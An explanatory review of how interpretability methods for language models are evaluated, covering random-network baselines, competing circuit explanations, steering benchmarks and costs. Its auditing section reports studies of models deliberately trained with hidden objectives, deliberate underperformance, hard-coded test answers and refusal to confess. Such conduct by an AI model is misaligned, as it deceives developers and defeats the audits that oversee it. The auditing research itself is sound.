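In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar false positives for language models and proposes a simple check. Researchers apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights, and calculate

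p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 7 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this check to probes, using 100 random networks each time. In BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but did not do significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on random networks only at the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, a probe for the latitude and longitude of places explained about 45% of the variation from the word vectors alone, and about 38% after those vectors had passed through random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than probes on the random layers.

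A probe can predict a review's sentiment even from the activations of a random network, because they still reflect which words were in the review and the probe can learn which words are positive. A probe's accuracy on a trained model therefore doesn't show that the model itself computed the sentiment.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem as probes. The paper cites a study by Heap and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features even from random transformers. But as with the sanity checks for input attribution, passing a test against a random model is only weak evidence that an explanation is right.

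### When several explanations fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough for them to check almost every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, each assigning a logical operation to every neuron. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect ways to map those algorithms onto the network.

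As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one interpretation.

Some of these explanations are counted separately even though they are similar. For one network, Méloux and colleagues list two formulas that use the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped, so "A or B" in one becomes "neither A nor B" in the other. But other explanations place the same operation in different neurons, so they conflict on how the network works.

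For example, suppose that on the Dallas prompt two attention heads each carry "Texas" to the last word, and either signal is enough to produce "Austin". A circuit with only the first head, one with only the second, and one with both all give the right answer when everything else is ablated. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between the two single-head circuits. A researcher can test the candidates by inserting "Texas" into the first head while the model reads the Oakland prompt. The model answers "Austin", which the circuit with only the second head fails to predict. Doing the same with the second head rules out the circuit with only the first, leaving the one with both. The dead-salmon paper proves this for a minimal network with two redundant paths, but adds that in larger networks nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

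Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. That can be true even if many explanations fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues suggest that having many such explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model, as long as the one they use works for that purpose. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model really identifies Texas. Language models are very different from these toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to them. However, they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

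### Benchmarks with known answers

The clearest way to compare methods is to test them on a case where researchers already know the right explanation. CEBaB, the set of restaurant reviews that people edited one aspect at a time, comes close to such a case for concepts. The edited reviews show how much each change affects a model's output, and any method that predicts the size of that effect can be scored against them. Gat and colleagues used CEBaB to test 24 concept changes on five models. They also built a similar dataset about people's opinions on various topics, but GPT-4 wrote the counterfactuals that serve as the right answers, so errors in its edits become errors in the benchmark.

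For methods that study a model's internals, Barez and colleagues list several benchmarks besides the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. RAVEL tests whether methods can locate a given concept in the activations, AxBench tests whether they can steer a model towards a concept, and SAEBench measures how well sparse autoencoders work. These benchmarks mostly check whether an intervention has the expected effect, rather than comparing an explanation with a known mechanism. For training data and self-explanations, researchers create known answers by planting invented facts and hints.

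None of these benchmarks covers all five explaining factors. A researcher could come closer by training a small model on invented cities and states, and building in a concept that must represent the state before the model can name the capital. She would know which documents contained each fact, which word in the prompt should matter and where the intermediate step was. She could then check word scores, probes, circuits, document rankings and the model's own reasons against the same known answers. Success on such a model might not carry over to one that had learned its own way of producing "Austin".

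## Which explanations help people, and with what?

A faithful explanation can be useless to the person who receives it. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram. If the radiologist has already seen the lesion, the heatmap doesn't help them diagnose it or decide what to do next.

### Who wants an explanation?

Developers want to know why a model fails and how to fix it. If a model answers "Houston" to the Dallas question, a developer might patch components to find where the error arises, or look for training documents that taught it. Calderon and Reichart describe researchers who used attribution scores to find neurons that stored facts, then changed those neurons to edit the facts. Some development work, such as ranking several models by gender bias, needs only a diagnostic set.

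Auditors and regulators can often ignore a model's internals too. A regulator may only need to know whether a model works about equally well for two groups of people, and with model-agnostic methods she can run the same tests on every company's model. United States law prohibits discrimination in credit decisions, so a lender there could change only the applicant's sex in a set of loan applications and compare the results.

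Scientists often use a model to learn about the world. In one of Calderon and Reichart's examples, Lissak and colleagues interpreted a model's representations of Facebook posts and identified boredom as a new risk factor for suicidal thoughts. Neuroscientists compare a model's activations with recordings of brain activity, which is why 64% of the neuroscience papers in Calderon and Reichart's collection used probing.

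People affected by a decision want to know about their own case, and usually what they could do about it. A counterfactual such as "with a higher income, you would have got the loan" covers both. But a faithful counterfactual can be no help, as with "if you were younger, you would have got the loan."

Practice is less orderly than this matching. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about explanations. About 59% wanted to understand patterns in data, 59% wanted to increase trust, and 53% wanted to debug a model, while only 9% mentioned regulation. About three quarters found explanations at least moderately helpful, but that figure may be too high because people who like explanations are more likely to answer a survey about them. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which practitioners were sometimes enthusiastic about explanations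 they had misunderstood.

### What researchers publish

Calderon and Reichart tried to infer people's needs from published papers. They retrieved 14,676 papers and used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to screen the titles and abstracts. This left 2,009 papers from 2015 to 2024, and the model labelled the kind of method in each. One of the two researchers then labelled 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model about the paradigm in 92% of cases.

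The differences between fields are large. These are the shares for papers from 2023 and 2024 that used large language models:

| Paradigm | Language-processing research | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language explanations | 30.8% | 48.7% |
| Feature attributions, without LIME and SHAP | 19.4% | 24.3% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Probing | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| Self-explaining models | 4.8% | 6.1% |
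| Counterfactuals | 4.3% | 1.7% |

Calderon and Reichart conclude that people who don't develop models care less about their internals. This is plausible, but publication counts are weak evidence of what is useful. The study counted papers that propose or discuss a method as well as papers that use one, so a method could be counted even if nobody used it. The study also left out developers who used a method to fix a model but published nothing.

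Convenience also affects the counts. Anyone can ask a chat model to explain its answer, and LIME and SHAP are available as well-documented software. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 53% chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. Calderon and Reichart find the rapid spread of natural language explanations concerning because researchers still dispute their reliability.

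Some of the numbers are also very small. The percentages for other fields are consistent with a total of 115 papers, which would make 2.6% three papers. Over the decade, the study found nine mechanistic papers outside language processing and computer science. It ended in mid-2024, before Anthropic published its circuit for the Dallas prompt.

Moshkovitz and colleagues looked more directly at usefulness in their review of 617 papers from 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method and only 11% included a user study, though they left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. They also found that 76% "demonstrate or discuss" a concrete practical effect. The share that demonstrated one could be much lower, because a paper could qualify by discussing a possible application. The researchers checked only 25 of the language model's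 answers and agreed with 88% of them, so the labels are less certain than those in Calderon and Reichart's study.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished evaluations in which experts do their real work, those in which laypeople do a simplified task, and those without people. Most user studies of language models are the second type. In a common design, which Hase and Bansal used in 2020, participants predict a model's answers first without explanations and then with them. The gain in accuracy measures what researchers call simulatability.

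Hong and Roth's study used this design with 28 people, who saw GPT-4's answer to a question such as "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and predicted its answer to a variant, such as one about a sports car. Their accuracy rose by only two percentage points. When language models made the predictions instead, the average gains were about 15 points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one.

Part of this difference may come from the scoring. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker model started at 40.5%, which is worse than guessing, apparently because it could decline to answer, so some of its gain may come from answering more often. Even so, the results are a reason to be cautious about studies that use a model in place of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defends this practice by arguing that the models' scores correlate with people's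 ratings of how useful explanations are. But the scores could correlate with those ratings and still greatly overstate how much people gain.

With that caveat, a later study allows a direct comparison between input attribution and self-explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave three models with seven or eight billion parameters 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, with and without an explanation of the first answer. Averaged over the three models, the gains in exactly correct predictions were:

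| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 21.5 |
| The sentence with the highest attribution score | 13.8 |
| That sentence and its most important words | 8.6 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.5 |
| The top-scoring evidence, rewritten by a language model | 2.1 |
| The highest-scoring words alone | −0.3 |

The usefulness of an input attribution depended on whether it highlighted single words or whole sentences. In a long passage, learning that "1263" was important does not help much without the sentence around it. Fluent rewriting didn't help either, perhaps because it lost the passage's exact wording.

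The large gain from chain of thought is harder to interpret. Some of the questions had no answer in the passage, and the written reasoning could show that a model had identified them as unanswerable. In one case, the passage mentioned an office of Western medicine, but the question was when the office of Eastern medicine was founded. The predictor first guessed a date, but after reading the reasoning it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Hong and Roth's earlier study used general-knowledge questions without passages, which may be why chain of thought had no advantage there.

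Much of the benefit also came from information about the passage or the task that would have helped people predict any of the models' answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points, roughly three quarters as much.

Knowing when to distrust a model's answer is a different problem from predicting that answer. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on knowing when to distrust one. A model has solved an olympiad mathematics problem, and entrants must use its internals to judge whether it would still succeed if the problem changed slightly, for example if a triangle had sides of different lengths. Guessing would be right half the time. In the organisers' trials on an eight-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time, give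 or take 7.5 points, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, give or take 10. The probe may therefore be little better than guessing. The classifier did better, but it only flags an answer as doubtful and doesn't explain what is wrong with it.

### Do internals help auditors find hidden behaviour?

Auditing is harder when a model conceals what the auditor is looking for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how developers score its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. In a similar exercise by Taylor and colleagues, auditors limited to exchanging text with the models could not identify those that deliberately underperformed.

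Such exercises are realistic, but four teams and one model are too few to show which tools are best, and the same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with a language model. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a stricter method for half.

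The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool. Some of the overall results:

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
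| A helper model gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Reports from an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no explanation of the model's internals. The five tools that used internals were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an Activation Oracle. Among models trained with the milder method, these five raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for those trained on documents, but made almost no difference for those trained on conversations. They lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on models trained with the stricter method.

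The averages obscure some cases where internal tools helped. One of the document-trained models was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the autoencoder and 14 with the oracle, though two of the helper-model tools reached 15. No internal tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. Getting that model to write users' messages exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs, because the invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

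The investigator also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated at programming by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. Honesty steering was worse than no steering because it made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

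A skilled person might have used the internal evidence better than Haiku did. But the models may have been unusually easy to audit with internal tools, since narrow training of this kind leaves clear traces in activations. The benchmark also has no tools based on input attribution or training data attribution. For now, its results suggest that an auditor should start with a large and varied set of prompts, and use internal methods to look for ideas that the prompts didn't turn up.

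### Steering against simple baselines

If researchers have found the direction that stands for Texas, they should be able to use it to make a model write about Texas. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this for 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models, and compared the results with simply asking for the concept in the prompt. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and read as fluent text (f). The combined score is

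score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A fluent response that is full of references to Texas but only partly follows the instruction scores 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. It would score 0 if it ignored the instruction entirely.

The benchmark also tests whether each method can detect a concept in a text, which it measures by AUC:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
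| Best fine-tuning method | – | 0.741 |
| A direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |

The probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. A direction that reliably shows whether a text is about Texas may do little to change what the model writes. The autoencoder did poorly at both tasks. Even word counts detected concepts better, although they probably worked better on the artificial test texts than they would on ordinary writing.

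Supporters of sparse autoencoders reply that the benchmark used the wrong features. Its concepts came from automatic labels that describe when a feature is active, which need not match what the feature does to the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) selected features by their effect on the output and nearly tripled the autoencoder's score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On several topics, steering then came close to one of the benchmark's fine-tuning baselines, but it still scored below prompting. They also made their test easier by keeping only the features that best matched a tag, whereas a developer usually starts with a concept and needs a feature for it.

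Steering has improved without autoencoders too. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains small changes to the activations to imitate a prompt's effect on them. At equal coherence, these changes brought out personality traits such as flattery slightly better than prompting in two Llama models and clearly better in Qwen2.5 7B (83.9 against 71.6 out of 100). They were worse than a prompt at making Gemma 2 9B follow formatting instructions (71.9% against 85.7% success). Using both raised success to 93.1%, so steering may be most useful as an addition to a prompt.

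Other criticisms concern the benchmark itself. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that many of its concepts are very narrow. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that the benchmark checks for side effects only through fluency and instruction following, so it could miss a decline in a steered model's arithmetic. Prompting is also not the best method for every task. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), it brought models' representations closer to people's judgements when the task was to compare things by kind, but not by size.

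Steering is also only one use of an explanation. A prompt can make a model write about Texas, but it can't show that the model identified Texas as an intermediate step in producing "Austin". AxBench is good evidence that a developer who wants to change a model's output should try a prompt first, but much weaker evidence about whether autoencoders help researchers discover how a model works.

### The pragmatic and ambitious positions

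Researchers disagree about how much results like these should guide the field. Barez and colleagues list six research orientations, including pragmatic interpretability, which they describe as work on safety interventions guided by proxy tasks (measurable stand-ins for the problems researchers care about). Ambitious interpretability aims to understand the model's mechanisms completely. Neel Nanda and colleagues defended the pragmatic position in 2025, and Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse models, defended the ambitious one.

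The best argument for the pragmatic position is that testing on measurable tasks reveals failures that are easy to miss when an explanation is convincing. Sparse autoencoders produced sensible-looking features for years before AxBench compared them with prompting. Someone with a practical problem also rarely needs to understand the whole network. If a model keeps naming Houston as the capital of Texas, a developer can correct the training data and check whether the answer changes, without knowing how the model retrieves capitals.

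The best argument for the ambitious position is that success on a proxy task may not carry over to the cases that matter most. On AuditBench's hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stricter training against confession, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and most made the results worse. A researcher who had tested the tools only on the easiest models would have concluded that several of them worked. Behavioural tools also depend on somebody finding a prompt that brings out the behaviour, which a complete account of the computation would not require.

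Such an account is a long way off. Researchers can't yet say what the direct connection to "Austin" is, even for an eight-word prompt about Dallas, and a partial account may leave out the part that an auditor needs. The pragmatic position is therefore better supported for anyone choosing a method today, mainly because it requires a comparison with a simple method. The ambitious programme makes most sense as a long-term bet that it will help with models that behave well whenever someone tests them. AuditBench's hardest models would be a good place to look for early signs of this, because the simple methods have already failed there.

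## What does each kind cost?

Several of the simple methods that did well in those comparisons also need few resources. Asking for a concept in the prompt takes a few extra words, while training autoencoders for every layer of a model can require the resources of an industrial laboratory.

An explanation can require computation each time someone asks for it, one-time preparation, access to the model or its training data, and people's time. A method that needs little of one can need a lot of another. For example, a probe takes almost no computation to run, but it is useless to someone who can't get the model's activations.

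| Kind | Computing per explanation | Preparation | Access | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values | one run per word, up to millions for exact Shapley values | none | outputs, preferably with probabilities | little |
| Gradients for input words | one or a few passes | none | weights | little |
| Counterfactuals, diagnostic sets | one run per prompt | writing the prompts | outputs | high if people write the prompts |
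| Probes and lenses | almost none | small | activations; weights for some lenses | labelling examples for probes |
| Activation verbalisers | a second model writes each answer | usually training that model | activations | checking for invented details |
| Patching | one run per component | none | weights | choosing prompts, interpreting results |
| Circuits of learned features | a few passes, then follow-up tests | hundreds to thousands of GPU-hours | weights | hours per prompt |
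| Training data attribution | seconds to days | hours, or many training runs | weights and training data | reading the top documents |
| Self-explanation | tens to thousands of extra tokens | none | text | little, apart from checks |
| Built-in concepts | almost none | training a new model | control of training | choosing and checking concepts |

### Counting runs

Take a 200-token prompt and a model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads, the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. For a single prompt, the methods need roughly this many extra runs:

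| Method | Runs |
|---|---|
| Occlusion of every token | 200 |
| Exact Shapley values for 20 parts of the prompt | 1,048,576 |
| Patching every head | 1,024 |
| Patching every head at every token | 204,800 |
| Patching every connection between heads in different layers | 507,904 |
| Attribution patching for all the heads | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |

The Shapley figure is 2²⁰, or about a million, because each of the 20 parts can be present or absent. The eight-word Dallas prompt would require only 256 combinations, but treating 200 tokens separately would require about 10⁶⁰, so practical versions test only a sample of them. At an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens, occlusion would cost about 4 cents, and the million Shapley combinations would cost about $210 if blanks replaced the missing parts.

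A backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes roughly as much computing as two forward passes. Attribution patching therefore takes about as much as four forward passes, or 1/256 of the computing needed to patch every head. The saving is even larger for connections because, as Mueller and colleagues note, the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of connections.

The quicker estimate can be much less accurate. In the benchmark, averaging the gradient over five points took about five times as much computing but cut the error on the names task with Qwen-2.5 from 0.15 to 0.02. A more thorough version repeats the averaging for every layer, which would take about 160 passes in the 32-layer model. It reduced the error on the names task only to 0.01, and on hard science questions with Llama 3.1 its error was higher than the simpler version's (0.37 against 0.22). Averaging over five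 points seems worth the extra computing, but repeating it for every layer is hard to justify on these results.

### Storing and searching the training data

Influence functions avoid retraining the model for each document, but they need the table of second derivatives, which has a row and a column for every weight. A single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million weights, so its part of the table has

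(4,096 × 4,096)² ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries.

The Kronecker-factored approximation, on which EK-FAC builds, replaces this with one table for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. As Barez and colleagues explain, these have

4,096² + 4,096² ≈ 34 million entries.

At four bytes per entry, the storage needed falls from 1.1 petabytes to 134 megabytes. The two small tables can also be inverted separately, which takes far less computation than inverting the large one.

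The researcher still has to compare the answer's gradient with the gradient of every candidate document. *Usable XAI* (2024) reports that, after hours of preparation, comparing one answer with 500 training examples took about three minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model on eight A100 GPUs. At that rate, 3.8 million examples would take about 16 days.

Storing the gradients in advance saves computation but takes space. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one example's gradient fills 140 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so the gradients for 3.8 million examples would fill 532 petabytes. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a system that handled a model and a fine-tuning set of these sizes by compressing each gradient twice. It first projects the gradient to a smaller table, then stores that table as a product of thin tables. The second step can shrink a 1,000 by 1,000 table from a million numbers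 to 2,000. It matters because without it, loading the stored gradients takes about 96% of the time for a query.

Each shortcut can reduce accuracy. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compares EK-FAC on a whole small model with a version that ignores the attention weights. Ignoring them cut the time per query from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds but lowered the score for approximation quality from 0.612 to 0.523. Preparation took well over an hour either way, so the time saved seems small unless someone has many queries. *dattri-LLM* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in three models with up to seven billion parameters, where keeping more of each gradient made the scores more accurate but slower to compute.

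### Training autoencoders and transcoders

Published figures for the compute needed to learn features vary widely. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) and *CLT-Forge* (2026) report the compute used in actual training runs on small models, while Ameisen and colleagues estimate it for two larger ones. A GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour, and an H100 does considerably more in that time than an A100.

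| What they trained | Model | GPU-hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder for one layer | Qwen3-1.7B | 116 (A100) | *Teach the Way It Thinks* |
| Cross-layer transcoder, about 1 million features | Llama 3.2 1B | 136 (H100) | *CLT-Forge* |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 2 million features | Gemma 2 2B | 210 (H100, estimate) | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 5 million features | Gemma 2 9B | 3,844 (H100, estimate) | Ameisen and colleagues |

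If a GPU-hour cost $3, the two estimates would come to about $630 and $11,500. Cross-layer transcoders are expensive because they are larger than the models they explain. In a model with 26 layers, each feature has one vector for reading and an average of 13.5 for writing. With 2 million features and 2,304 numbers per vector, the transcoder for Gemma 2 2B would have about 67 billion weights, roughly 25 times as many as the model.

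The final training run accounts for only part of the compute. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 hours on H200 GPUs, while the runs and trials of different settings on one layer took about 300 hours.

Covering every layer of several models takes far more computing and storage. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. They used more than 20% of the computing that went into training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, including about 100 tebibytes for one location in one layer of the nine-billion-parameter model. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Gemma Scope 2*, required about 110 petabytes of storage and more than a trillion trained parameters. In its technical paper,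 McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that the computing for a model spanning several layers grows with the square of the number of layers unless the software skips inactive features. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest of the five Gemma 3 models.

Researchers can reduce these costs. *Group-SAE* (2024) gives the cost of separate autoencoders for L layers as

A + L × T

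where A is the cost of computing the activations and T the cost of training one autoencoder. Sharing autoencoders among similar layers replaces L with the number of groups, G. If A is 8 times T, going from 32 layers to 8 groups reduces the total from 40T to 16T, a saving of 60%.

Storing activations is also optional. According to *Llama Scope* (2024), a single A100 can train an autoencoder on an eight-billion-parameter model if the software computes activations as needed, but it may have to recompute them for the next autoencoder. Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them once, so storage makes sense for a laboratory that trains many autoencoders on the same activations.

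Researchers who study Gemma can download trained autoencoders instead of training their own. But this also gives them a reason to study Gemma rather than the model they care about.

### Naming the features

Somebody then has to work out what millions of features stand for. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 70B write descriptions from 40 examples per feature, at an estimated $200 per million features. Checking the descriptions costs much more. They compared several ways to score a description, and asked people to rate descriptions of 81 features:

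| How a model scores the description | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the description and texts that activate the feature | $50 | 0.32 |
| Detection: say which texts activate the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing: say whether the right words are marked | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation: predict the feature's strength at each word | $3,600 | 0.60 |

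The cheapest method agreed with people least, but the most expensive agreed with them no better than detection did. At these prices, describing Gemma Scope's 30 million features would cost about $6,000, and checking the descriptions by fuzzing would cost about $200,000.

Actual costs can be higher than estimated. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending $5 to describe 540 features and $45 to score the descriptions, a total of about 9 cents per feature. Prices have fallen since Paulo and colleagues made their estimates. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) puts the cost of detection at $58 per 100,000 features with a cheaper scorer.

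Agents that test and revise their own descriptions cost more than a single attempt because they call a language model several times for each feature, as *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) notes. The extra work often didn't help when the agent used a weak model. With GPT-4o mini, the original description remained the best for 39% of 1,500 features, compared with 17% of 60 features with Claude Sonnet 4.

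Human inspection is still expensive by comparison. In *DECODE* (2026), three experts paid $70 an hour looked for faults in the automatic labelling of 16,384 features. They inspected a selection, and software extended their judgements to the rest. At one minute per feature, inspecting all of them would have taken 273 hours and cost about $19,000.

Circuits also take human time to interpret for each new prompt, because even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Experts can misinterpret features, too. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature responded to sums ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They noticed the mistake only because they could check every possible addition problem, which is impossible for most subjects.

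### Written reasoning and retraining

Chain of thought takes little computation for a single answer. Writing 500 tokens of reasoning takes about as much as reading the 200-token prompt two and a half times, or about an eightieth of what occlusion takes. But writing is slower than reading for the same amount of computation, because the model writes tokens one at a time.

Generating written reasoning adds a cost to every answer, whether or not anyone reads it. At an illustrative $5 per million output tokens, a million answers with 500 tokens of reasoning each would cost an extra $2,500, while occlusion on a random thousand of those answers would cost about $40. If the model needs the reasoning to get the answer right, the developer would pay for it anyway, so the explanation adds no cost. Testing whether the answer depends on the reasoning costs extra. For instance, cutting off a 20-sentence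 chain of reasoning after each sentence takes 20 more runs.

Intrinsic designs have the opposite pattern, with nearly all the work at the start. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens, that is 4.8 × 10²² operations, or about 27,000 H100-hours at the efficiency that Ameisen and colleagues assumed. This is seven times their estimate for the Gemma 2 9B transcoder. Labelling the training data with concepts takes additional work.

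The comparison depends on whether the model has already been trained. A developer who was going to train a model anyway has to do only the additional work, which may be modest for a concept module and large for weight-sparse training. Someone who already has a finished model would have to do a whole new training run, and would then have an explanation of a different model.

### When the weights are not available

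Paying rarely gets outsiders more access to a closed model. Developers generally let them send and receive text, but not read activations, compute gradients or replace the output of an attention head. Outsiders can therefore use occlusion, LIME, sampled Shapley values, counterfactuals, diagnostic sets and self-explanations. Some providers show only a summary of a model's chain of thought, which limits what outsiders can learn from it.

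Even the remaining methods become more expensive if a service returns words without probabilities. An outsider would have to estimate the probability of "Austin" by asking repeatedly. With a true probability of 0.9, the typical error after 100 answers is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03.

Occluding the 200-token prompt would then take 20,000 runs instead of 200 and would still miss most effects smaller than a few percentage points.

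Using a closed model as a tool also costs more when its probabilities are unavailable. The $3,600 simulation method needs the scorer's probabilities for the words in its prompt, but according to Paulo and colleagues, the providers of leading closed models don't reveal them. The scorer can instead write out its prediction for every word, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet this raises the estimated price for 100,000 features from $31,500 to $219,100.

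Outside researchers can prompt a closed model hundreds of times to look for signs that it identifies Texas before it answers "Austin", but its answers are only suggestive. To replace the internal representation of "Texas" with "California", they have to use an open model and hope that the closed one works the same way.
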